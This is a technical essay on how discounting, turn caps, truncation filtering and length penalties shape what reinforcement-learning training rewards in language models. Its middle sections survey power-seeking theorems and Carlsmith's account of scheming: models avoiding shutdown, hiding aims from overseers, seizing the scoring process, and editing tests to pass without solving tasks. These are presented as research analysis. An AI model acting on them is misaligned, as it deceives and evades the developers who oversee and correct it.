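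### Indifference and preference

At γ = 1, two routes with the same chance of success have the same expected return, even if one is longer, so an undiscounted objective does not favour delay.

*Exercises 06*, a problem sheet from the Technical University of Munich, gives a familiar example of this indifference. A robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and the goal is to maximize the undiscounted total. After training for a while, the robot shows no improvement. If every run continues until the robot gets out, even random wandering eventually earns the full reward, so training has no basis for preferring a faster or slower route.

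Dewanto and Gallagher call the undiscounted total "underselective" in such cases, meaning it leaves ties that a stricter criterion would break. In their three-state example, two policies both collect a total reward of 2, but their discounted totals differ and only one is Blackwell optimal.

Because the objective is indifferent to delay, a useless setup step neither earns a reward nor incurs a penalty. The objective therefore doesn't push a model to start or stop checking the same file twice before every edit. Whether the model gains, keeps or loses such a habit depends on other influences, such as its behaviour before reinforcement learning, random variation in training and any bias in the estimator. Both an efficient trained model and one that takes many unnecessary steps are compatible with γ = 1.

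If a setup step raises the probability of success from p to p′, the undiscounted objective rewards the full increase. It also rewards acquisition steps, such as gaining access or computing power, when p′ > p, and theorems about power-seeking address how often such steps would meet this condition.

### Steps that can fail

Even at γ = 1, a longer route is free only if the extra steps are safe. Suppose each of the k setup steps has a probability h of ruining the attempt, and p′ is the success rate when none of them does. Setup then pays when

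(1 − h)ᵏ p′ > p

This is the original break-even condition with 1 − h in place of γ. In the worked example, if the success rate is 75% when setup goes well, the 30 setup turns lower the overall chance of success once h exceeds about 0.23% per turn. An agent that makes one fatal mistake in every 400 setup turns would do better to skip setup.

A discount applies equally to every step, whereas the risk of ruining an attempt depends on the action. Reading a file rarely does harm, but changing system permissions or deleting old data might. Undiscounted training therefore still discourages risky preparation, but only if the final check measures the damage and lowers the score for it.

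Language models also run risks when they write more. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) describes dead ends, points in a response from which a correct answer has become unlikely, often because the model is repeating itself or has strayed from the problem. More text can help a model find a solution when the risk of a dead end is low, but longer responses are more likely to fail when that risk is high.

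Their data fit this account but don't prove it. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, correct answers from a small reasoning model averaged about 3,500 tokens and incorrect ones about 11,500. Hard problems probably cause both long responses and errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure rate comes from length itself. A model that gets stuck also keeps writing until it reaches the token limit, which raises the average length of incorrect answers.

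### When failure scores below zero

The results so far assume that a failed attempt earns 0. Some training setups give it a negative score instead, and with discounting, an agent that expects to fail can then improve its return by stalling. For example, if failure earns −1 and γ = 0.99, a failure after 10 turns has a return of −0.91, while a failure after 40 turns has a return of −0.68.

With a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, a route of T steps that succeeds with probability p has an expected return of γ^(T−1)(2p − 1). If 0 < γ < 1, delay lowers the return when p is above one half and raises it when p is below one half, because 2p − 1 changes sign there. Discounting therefore encourages speed on easy problems and stalling on hard ones. At γ = 1 the return is 2p − 1, which ranks routes by success probability alone, as a reward of 1 or 0 would.

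When there is no limit on length, discounting can make it optimal to stall forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a line of positions from 0 to 5, with its goal at 5. Each move costs one more than the robot's current position, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step. Without a discount, staying has an infinite total cost, so the robot should walk. With a discount of 0.9, staying costs a total of 10 and walking costs about 11.4, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With a discount of 0.95, staying costs 20 and walking costs about 13.1, so the robot should walk.

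Raising γ doesn't always help. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) constructs a task with a loop in which an agent receives a reward of −1 on one step and γ on the next. Each loop loses 1 − γ, so looping forever has an undiscounted return of −∞. Under discounting, however, each reward of γ exactly cancels the −1 that follows it, leaving only the first −1. Looping forever therefore has a discounted return of −1, which beats the −1 − γ for finishing the task, however close γ is to 1. The example is contrived, because the reward itself changes with γ. It doesn't contradict the shortest-route theorem, which assumes a maximum episode length and no negative rewards. The paper's general bound on the loss from discounting includes a term proportional to the maximum episode length times 1 − γ, which shrinks as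 γ rises if that length is fixed.

Negative scores can also affect response length through the advantage estimator when γ = 1. Fatemi and colleagues analyse PPO with λ below 1, where a final surprise affects mainly the last 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or about 20 at λ = 0.95. If training averages the loss over all tokens in a response, the average penalty per token for a wrong answer shrinks as the response grows. With a final surprise of −0.5 and accurate predictions elsewhere, the average advantage is about −0.01 for a 1,000-token response and −0.001 for a 10,000-token response. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. When rewards are positive, the effect favours shorter responses instead, because short successes receive more encouragement per token.

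To test their analysis, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed, so every attempt scored −0.5. As predicted, the loss fell as responses grew longer. But the analysis assumes that the value function's predictions barely change from token to token. For a 10,000-token response, errors of 0.00005 per token could be as large as the effect. The effect should also fade once the value function learns to predict −0.5 on such problems, because the final score then matches the prediction.

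Under GRPO, a failed response in a group with some successes has a negative advantage even when no raw score is negative. Fatemi and colleagues prove that lowering the probability of the token that ends a failed response reduces the GRPO loss, and they conclude that failures encourage longer responses. But the same update also lowers the probability of every other token in the response, including those that led the model to write at length, so the proof does not establish the net effect on length.

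## Formal arguments on whether free time favours acquiring resources

With γ = 1, acquiring a resource is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success, however long it takes. Access, money and computing power are useful for many tasks, so one might expect an undiscounted learner to gather them before starting almost anything. This is a special case of the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version holds that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The argument is stronger for an undiscounted learner, because an agent that discounts heavily places little value on benefits that come much later.

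### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved part of this argument for a simplified setting with finitely many states, each with a fixed reward. The agent collects the reward of its current state at every step, forever.

Their main example is a small diagram. From the starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Shutting down leads to a single state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can't leave a room once it enters. It can stay indefinitely in either inner state of the right-hand room, but in only one inner state of the left-hand room. If it visits the other left-hand inner state, it has to go straight back.

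Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return available from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

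Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives a single state's reward forever, which averages 0.5. In the right-hand room, it can settle on the higher of two rewards, which averages 0.67. The table also shows how often each first move is best.

| First move | Power as γ approaches 1 | Best move at γ = 0 | Best move as γ approaches 1 |
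|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 33% | 24% |
| Left-hand room | 0.58 | 33% | 29% |
| Right-hand room | 0.67 | 33% | 47% |

At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state, and each of its three options is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient agent considers where it can eventually settle, and the right-hand room gives it the most places to settle.

The general result does not depend on random rewards. If going left beats going right under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of the matching right-hand states makes going right better, because the right-hand room allows every pattern of visits that the left-hand room does. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, while some that favour right have no partner. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour going right in the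 sense that, among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states, going right wins at least as often as it loses.

This pairing works at every γ, but it requires a close match between the two rooms. For γ = 1, Turner and colleagues switch to the average reward per step over endless time, which depends only on where the agent ends up. Only the long-run outcomes then have to match, so the result covers many more environments. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, because a fatal move leads to a single game-over state while other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes open.

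The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. In one small environment, the move that leads to more power (0.75, compared with 0.67 for the alternative) is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

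### What carries over to a single episode

Language-model training also uses γ = 1, but its episodes always end, and the model usually has to end them, by submitting an answer, before it can receive a score. In an endless process, shutdown is a disadvantage because it ends the agent's choice of future rewards. The average-reward theorem doesn't help here either. Over endless time, a single reward of 1 followed by nothing averages 0 per step, so a policy that always succeeds would tie with one that always fails.

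*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a model closer to this setting. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and only the final outcome has value. Each plan produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. By Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

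Tarsney considers an agent with unknown goals that picks at random between equally good options. The agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but it might not, because the additional lotteries that position offers may be no better for its particular goal. The choice is certain only if the position improves the agent's prospects whatever its goal. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to doing this.

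The argument also covers information. An agent can always ignore what it learns, so information never makes its best plan worse if getting it doesn't reduce the reward. At γ = 1, the time spent reading a file doesn't reduce the reward.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can settle all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it give one outcome a probability of 25% and splits the remainder equally among the other nine. An agent that is content with any of nine outcomes is certain to be satisfied in the first position but has a 92% chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an 11% chance in the first and a 25% chance in the second.

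In training, the developer has already fixed the goal. With a pass-or-fail score, the value of a position is the highest probability of passing that the agent can reach from it. A resource therefore has value only if it raises that probability, however useful it would be for other tasks. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already good or seeking power has serious drawbacks. For example, if a model already passes a task 99% of the time, complete control of the environment would add at most one percentage point.

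### The reset limit

Free setup time therefore favours acquiring a resource only if the resource raises the score on the current task before the environment resets. Suppose a coding agent that normally passes 70% of its tasks spends 20 turns opening an account. The account would raise its success rate to 80% in each of the next ten episodes, but the distraction lowers its success rate in the current episode to 65%.

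Over all eleven episodes, the account would produce 0.95 more successes on average. But the current episode's return still falls by 0.05, and a reset normally deletes the account before the agent can benefit.

If acquiring a resource makes no difference to success, reward favours neither choice, and the model's earlier habits and chance determine whether it acquires the resource. Even a real difference may have little effect if training has what Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls "slack", which lets behaviour persist even though it earns less than the maximum reward. A model might then never learn to acquire a slightly useful resource, or might keep gathering one that slightly lowers its score.

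Access to the check itself may be the resource that most directly affects the score. A model that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the task. Without discounting, the steps spent gaining that access do not reduce the reward, and the benefit arrives before the reset.

The reset limit depends on where an episode really ends. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, a unit such as one game or one conversation, from the incentivized episode, the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The two can differ. In one test he discusses, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If a day is the incentivized episode, the agent should take the 1.

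Krueger and colleagues tried this in 2020 with simple agents. Those trained with basic policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, learned to take the reward of 1. However, some versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, learned to give the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm did not count rewards on later days. A form of population-based training, which repeatedly selects the best of many agents, also favoured giving. The standard language-model algorithms therefore appear to stay within the reset limit, but a developer who adds an outer round of selection could weaken it.

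If the environment is not fully reset between attempts, later attempts can benefit from files or access that survive, and training can reinforce the use of these resources. The earlier attempts get no credit for leaving them. Under GRPO, if attempts in one group shared an environment, an attempt that left resources for the others would raise their scores and therefore the group mean, which would lower its own advantage.

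### From optimal policies to trained models

The power-seeking theorems describe optimal policies for most reward functions, but developers choose a particular reward function and training produces an imperfect policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and add that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later work that extends the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn goals of their own.

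*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to learned goals. Its starting point is that training data can be consistent with several goals. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level", and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit the training data the training-compatible goal set, and they assume that training picks one of them at random.

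They then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or continue. A goal that makes shutting down optimal must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any state the agent could revisit often. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of those states makes continuing optimal. The swap changes no reward that the agent saw in training, so the new goal is also training-compatible. With n such states to swap, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, or 90% when n = 9.

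The discount factor γ determines which states count, because a state's expected number of visits must exceed one after discounting. A state that the agent can enter on its next step and stay in forever counts at any γ above 0, but one 50 steps further away counts only if γ exceeds about 0.944. A higher γ therefore increases n and strengthens the result.

The proof's reliance on repeated visits also means that it doesn't cover a single terminal reward. If a goal gives reward only once, as passing a test does, returning to the same state adds nothing. The discounted count then can't exceed 1, and the argument fails even at γ = 1. A model trained on terminal rewards could still learn a goal that gives reward repeatedly, such as keeping a program running, but the theorem doesn't show that it would. The proof also assumes that the learned goal has the same γ as the environment, but a model may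 discount future rewards differently from the way its training did.

Turner later rejected this style of reasoning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he describes his two papers on power-seeking as "irrelevant counting arguments". He borrows a comparison from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Almost all functions that fit a neural network's training examples in four-digit addition give wrong answers on new examples. Judging by the number of functions, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learns to add. Training does not sample at random from the solutions that fit. This counts directly against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a random draw, although it doesn't show which goals training does favour.

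Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the count depends on how one draws the diagram. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could reply that a capable agent would find all the harmless states much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

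Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it even if this greatly harmed others. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A trained model might have similar values. Training with a pass-or-fail check would instil them only if the check scored how the model obtained its resources. Otherwise, they would have to come from other training.

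Another objection is that reward need not become the model's goal. Turner argues that in modern methods, reward mainly controls the strength of updates to the model's parameters, and that researchers have no example of a trained system that intentionally seeks to maximize its reward. This objection weakens predictions about new situations, since they often assume that a model pursues the quantity used to train it. It matters less for behaviour in training. If gaining access makes success more likely, successful attempts will include that step more often than failed ones, and the updates will make the step more probable whether or not the model wants access.

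Turner's essay mainly concerns models that developers pre-train and then adjust lightly with human feedback. In the comments, a reader asked about training powerful models for a very long time on rewards for outcomes, until they learn to pursue goals in many circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", since training for agency may well produce it, though he didn't think disaster would be the default result. Long reinforcement learning on terminal rewards is closer to the reader's case than to the essay's.

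More recent work has not shown that the results for optimal policies extend to trained ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on the power-seeking theorems only in settings where researchers can prove or measure the effect, such as optimal policies and small simulated worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

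The reset limit applies to what training rewards, but a model could still come to care about what happens afterwards. *Scheming AIs* examines this possibility because it is one of three conditions for what Carlsmith calls scheming, performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The other two are that the model understands its situation and believes that earning reward now will serve its longer-term goal.

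Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. Carlsmith points out that the goals "maximize coins in the next ten minutes" and "maximize coins over all time" might earn the same reward. Training would then put no direct pressure on the model to adopt the longer-term goal, but might produce it anyway, for example if that goal were simpler to represent. Training would penalize the model for giving up coins within the ten minutes to get more later, though this behaviour could survive if the pressure against it were weak enough.

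On this account, the discount factor affects only the horizon within the episode. Even at γ = 1, consequences after the episode ends have no weight.

Carlsmith thinks that training on long episodes, such as ones that last a month, makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. The basic argument against such goals applies equally to month-long and five-minute episodes, because neither can directly reward a model for caring about the distant future. But a model trained on longer episodes would have more practice in reasoning about distant consequences, and its planning habits could attach to a longer-term goal. Carlsmith also suspects that a model used to planning a month ahead would more readily extend its concern indefinitely, but he calls this intuition hazy and says he doesn't know how to justify it.

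Long episodes can create risks even if the model doesn't care what happens after they end. A model that cares only about its score in a month-long episode would have a reason to help take control of the scoring process if the effort paid off within the month. *Scheming AIs* adds that such a model might also hide its aims if people would otherwise shut it down or modify it before the episode ended. This kind of acquisition satisfies the reset limit, because the model uses what it gains before the episode ends.

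Developers may also create longer-term goals on purpose. If they want a model to maximize a company's profit over a year, running many year-long episodes would take too long. They could instead use short episodes and reward actions they judge likely to raise profit later. Carlsmith notes that the model might just learn to please the developers judging it. But if the method works as intended, the model will pursue results far beyond the episode, and the developers may be unable to tell the goal they wanted from a harmful one that produces the same short-term behaviour.

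## Token budgets, turn caps and truncation penalties

Setting γ to 1 removes only one of the ways training discourages long attempts. Every training run also stops attempts at some maximum length, and many developers lower the scores of long responses. Depending on their design, these rules can leave setup unpenalized, penalize it slightly or make it impossible.

### A hard limit as a price on time

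Under a limit of H turns, an attempt that succeeds by turn H gets the full reward regardless of how many turns it used, while one that needs more than H turns gets no reward.

Let L be the length of a direct route that succeeds with probability p, and L′ the length of a setup route that succeeds with probability p′. If an attempt's length is unrelated to whether its answer is right, setup pays when

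p′ × P(L′ ≤ H) > p × P(L ≤ H)

In the earlier worked example, the direct route takes 10 turns and succeeds 70% of the time, while the setup route takes 40 turns and succeeds 75% of the time. In the last column below, the setup route's length is normally distributed with a mean of 40 turns and a standard deviation of 10.

| Turn cap | Direct route | Setup route, always 40 turns | Setup route, 40 turns on average |
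|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.631 |
| 60 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| 80 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

When attempt lengths are fixed, a cap of 30 turns rules out setup, and a cap of 50 doesn't affect it. When lengths vary, about 16% of setup attempts run past 50 turns, which makes the direct route better under a 50-turn cap. The two routes are equally good at a cap of about 55 turns.

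An extra turn lowers the success rate more when attempts already run close to the cap. Under the 50-turn cap, one more setup turn lowers it by 0.04 percentage points if attempts average 20 turns, by 0.4 points if they average 30 and by 1.9 points if they average 40. The effect of a 0.99 discount per turn varies much less, with an extra turn lowering the expected return by about 0.006 at 20 turns and about 0.005 at 40. An agent that knows how many turns remain can reduce the risk of hitting the cap by cutting its preparation short, so the table probably overstates the loss for such an agent.

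### Attempts that reach the limit

Many developers treat an attempt that the limit cuts off as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a punitive score as the default but warns that it can penalize sound reasoning just for being too long. The alternative is overlong filtering, which leaves these attempts out of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this filter as a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if response i contains an end-of-response marker and 0 if it doesn't. Only responses with mᵢ = 1 contribute to the loss.

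Filtering can remove the price that the limit would otherwise put on time. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, demonstrate this for PPO. Let C be the event that an attempt finishes before the limit, and suppose that both the policy and the value function learn only from finished attempts. An accurate value function then predicts E[R | C], the average reward among finished attempts, and the expected update is

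E[(R − E[R | C]) ∇log π(τ) | C]

where π(τ) is the probability of the whole attempt τ. This expression is also the gradient of E[R | C]. Training therefore improves the average score of finished attempts and puts no direct pressure on the model to finish. (The result treats a whole response as one action, and it need not hold exactly when PPO assigns credit token by token.)

In the worked example, this objective favours setup by 0.75 to 0.70 under the 50-turn cap, even though only 63% of setup attempts succeed in time. It would also favour setup under the 30-turn cap, which cuts off 84% of setup attempts.

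Zhou and colleagues observed the predicted effect when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. With filtering in both networks, the reward among finished attempts rose, but the share of attempts cut off approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. Without filtering, the reward repeatedly collapsed. Training was most stable when they filtered only the policy's update and let the value function learn from every attempt, though truncation still spiked near step 160.

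If the cut-off attempts stay in the value function's training data, training again rewards finishing. Under the 50-turn cap, an accurate value function would predict 0.63 for the setup route. Finished attempts average 0.75, so their average advantage is 0.12, and training makes finishing more likely. Under GRPO, the effect of filtering should depend on whether the cut-off attempts' scores still count towards the group mean.

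The best rule also seems to depend on how often responses reach the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested filtering out unfinished responses at successive stages of training on mathematics. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, filtering helped because negative scores for unfinished responses added a lot of noise. At about 32,000 tokens, treating unfinished responses as failures gave better results, particularly on programming benchmarks, and made responses more concise. Another project, Skywork-OR1, had found no clear benefit from filtering at 8,000 tokens, so the evidence for filtering at the shorter limit is mixed.

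### Penalties that begin near the limit

A graded penalty gives the model some warning before the limit. DAPO adds the following term to the score of a response with |y| tokens:

- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − |y|) / L_cache, if |y| is between L_max − L_cache and L_max
- −1, if |y| > L_max

Here L_max is 20,480 tokens and L_cache is 4,096, so the penalty begins after 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480. Since the recipe scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5. A correct answer at the limit gets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

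There is no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that point, another 500 tokens lower the reward by 0.12. The rewards for success and failure differ by 2, so those 500 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by at least 6 percentage points. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so unlike a plain cap, it gives the model some incentive to end a hopeless attempt, but only in the last fifth of the allowed length.

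DAPO's ablation starts from an ordinary GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Adding overlong filtering raised the score to 36%, then modifying the PPO-style clipping raised it to 38%, and then adding the graded penalty raised it to 41%. The experiment added these techniques cumulatively, so the penalty's 3-point gain might have been different without filtering.

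*VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either technique on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because the longest attempts no longer incurred a penalty. The graded penalty produced the shortest, and the paper concludes that this limited both exploration and performance. The response lengths fit the incentives each rule creates, but the accuracy results differ from DAPO's.

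Later recipes often keep DAPO's formula but change where the penalty starts. *ReSPO* (2026) starts it at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at 8,192, so the penalty applies to half of the allowed length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses a 2,048-token penalty zone and gives −2 to any response without an answer in the required format. Even without the length penalty, a response cut off before its final answer would therefore score lower than a finished wrong answer, which gets −1.

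### Charges that begin with the first token

Other rules put a price on length throughout the response. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, compares responses to the same prompt. For response i with length ℓᵢ, it computes

λᵢ = 0.5 − (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct response receives λᵢ, so the bonus falls from 0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives λᵢ or 0, whichever is lower.

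The penalty per token under this rule depends on the lengths of the other responses in the group. If lengths range from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, 100 extra tokens lower a correct response's reward by about 0.03. If they range from 3,900 to 4,000, the same 100 tokens lower it by 1. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) argues against applying the rule to wrong answers, because a model could then improve its score by writing less without solving more problems. It reports that a similar method, which rewards brevity only among correct answers, maintains higher accuracy.

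L1, a model that Aggarwal and Welleck trained in 2025 to follow a length given in the prompt, uses a target instead of a comparison with other responses. For a response of n tokens and a target of n*, one version of its reward is

1[correct] − α|n* − n|

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This version penalizes responses for being too short as well as too long, so extra tokens raise the score until the response reaches the target. A second version treats the target as a maximum. It multiplies the correctness score by α(n* − n) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If α is 0.0003, each token has a price only within about 1,700 tokens of the target. A correct answer much shorter than the target gets the full reward, and one much longer gets nothing.

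For search agents, *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) rewards unused budget, but only when the answer is correct:

R_abs = 1[correct] × (B_total − B_used) / B_total

The method multiplies R_abs by a second factor that compares the attempt with the most efficient correct attempt in its group. Even without that factor, a small weight on R_abs can change which route has the higher average reward in the worked example. With a budget of 50 turns, a successful direct attempt leaves 80% of the budget unused and a successful setup attempt leaves 20%. If a developer adds R_abs to the success reward with weight w, the average reward is 0.70(1 + 0.8w) for the direct route and 0.75(1 + 0.2w) for the setup route. The direct route's average is higher for any w above about 0.12.

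Applying the same penalty to every task discourages preparation most where it is most useful, since hard problems usually need more work. Some developers therefore scale the penalty by difficulty, so that preparation is penalized least on the tasks where it is most likely to raise the chance of success. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* argues for penalizing long responses more heavily on easy questions, and its difficulty-aware method sets longer targets for hard ones.

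The strength of a penalty matters as much as its form. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied a penalty coefficient while keeping other settings fixed. At 1.0, responses became much shorter, but accuracy improved little over the starting model. As the coefficient fell, responses grew steadily longer, while accuracy improved and then levelled off. The researchers chose 0.33. Some penalties may do harm at any useful strength. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) tried a length penalty when training a model to write code for graphics processors and found that it degraded performance.

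DeepSeek ties the price to the user's request. In training *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it gave the model an effort level b between 1 and 100 and added this term to the reward:

r_len = −min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}, with k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, b_min is the lowest effort level used in training and C_max is the largest possible deduction. Training compares each response only with others at the same effort level. Raising the effort level by τ cuts the deduction per token by 63%. If τ were 25, the deduction per token at effort 100 would be about 2% of the deduction at effort 1.

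Once a response has incurred the maximum deduction, C_max, further tokens don't reduce its reward. If success is worth 1 and C_max is 0.2, any preparation that raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points increases the expected reward, however many tokens it takes. An ordinary discount, by contrast, eventually removes almost the whole reward, so it would discourage even very useful preparation that took long enough.

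### Budgets for agents

Developers who train agents can also limit turns, tool calls or the total tokens across an episode. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier projects using GRPO tuned the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour. In one simple game from their collection, for example, the agent has to guess a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Halving the remaining range each time takes at most six guesses. With a cap of six, this strategy would always succeed, whereas guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on would succeed only 12% of the time. With a cap of 50, both strategies would always succeed and earn the same reward, so training would not favour the faster one. A cap therefore encourages efficiency only if the developer knows roughly how long an efficient solution takes, which is hard to judge for open-ended work.

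Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared many of these rules directly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents complete requests by writing code that operates simulated apps, and on a small grid-based game. They used no discount, so any pressure to finish early came from the budget rules. The agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn.

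Agents trained on task success alone, with no consequence for exceeding the budget, spent about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated. The table compares several rules by their average gap to the best rule at each budget, counting only successes within the budget.

| Training rule | When extra steps start to cost | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the attempt at the budget | At the budget | 7.56 |
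| Let it finish, but score 0 if over budget | At the budget | 3.33 |
| Let it finish, but score −1 if over budget | At the budget | 6.00 |
| Linear charge on all spending | First step | 3.75 |
| Linear charge on overspending, adapted from DAPO | Beyond the budget | 14.01 |
| Learned penalty for going over, plus a linear charge on the excess | At the budget | 2.92 |

Letting over-budget attempts finish but giving them no reward worked better than stopping them at the budget. Lamb and colleagues explain that the steps taken after the budget runs out remain in the training data, so training can discourage them. Agents trained with the penalty of −1 usually kept to their budgets best, but the penalty may also have made them too cautious near the limit. The rule adapted from DAPO probably did badly because a success slightly over budget still earned nearly full reward in training but counted as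 a failure in the test. Each comparison used a single random seed, so small differences between rules may not be reliable.

The unit of the budget also affects what agents learn to save. When Lamb and colleagues limited turns, three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per turn at a budget of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 at a budget of 32, while the agent trained only on success made about one. The limit on turns therefore encouraged the agents to fit more work into each turn, which saves turns but doesn't necessarily reduce the total work.

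*Kimi K2.5* (2026) deliberately encourages a similar response. In this system from Moonshot AI, a main agent can create subagents that work in parallel. The developers limit what they call critical steps:

Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

S_main(t) is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number subagent i takes. If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents that use 30, 12 and 12 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps instead of 55. A fourth subagent could take another 30 steps without using more of the limit.

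This means parallel preparation carries no penalty, provided the main task doesn't have to wait for it. In the worked example, the agent would gain nothing if all 30 setup turns had to come before the other 10. Moonshot AI also added small rewards for creating subagents and for completing their subtasks, because the main agent otherwise tended to do everything itself. It reduced these rewards to zero during training, so they encouraged the agent to try parallel work without rewarding it permanently.

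Context limits can restrict an episode even when its turn cap is generous, because a long record of tool calls uses up the tokens a model can process at once. Baronio and colleagues found that reasoning alone could bring the context to between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens within a few turns, so Kevin discards earlier reasoning and keeps summaries of it. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026) describes a similar approach in Composer 2, Cursor's programming agent, which writes a summary when its context fills up and then continues from it. The final reward applies to every token in the resulting chain, including the summaries. Early setup can therefore earn credit for a success several contexts later, as long as the summaries preserve what made the setup useful.

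Chroma's search agent Context-1 can hold about 32,000 tokens of context, and when it nears the limit, it has to discard documents or finish. Chroma also penalized the number of turns to discourage searches that find little new material. But without a reward for the relevant documents it encountered along the way, the agent learned to run one broad search and quit. Evidently, even a model under little pressure to finish quickly may not prepare thoroughly if training gives it too little credit for doing so.

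### Slow episodes in asynchronous training

Large training systems often generate attempts and update the model at the same time, so that fast attempts needn't wait for slow ones. This could put slow preparation at a disadvantage even though the reward doesn't penalize it. Suppose a system keeps 100 attempts running, half 10 turns long and half 40, and replaces each one as soon as it finishes. The first updates use only short attempts, because no long attempt has finished yet. The imbalance then disappears, since every long attempt is eventually used in an update.

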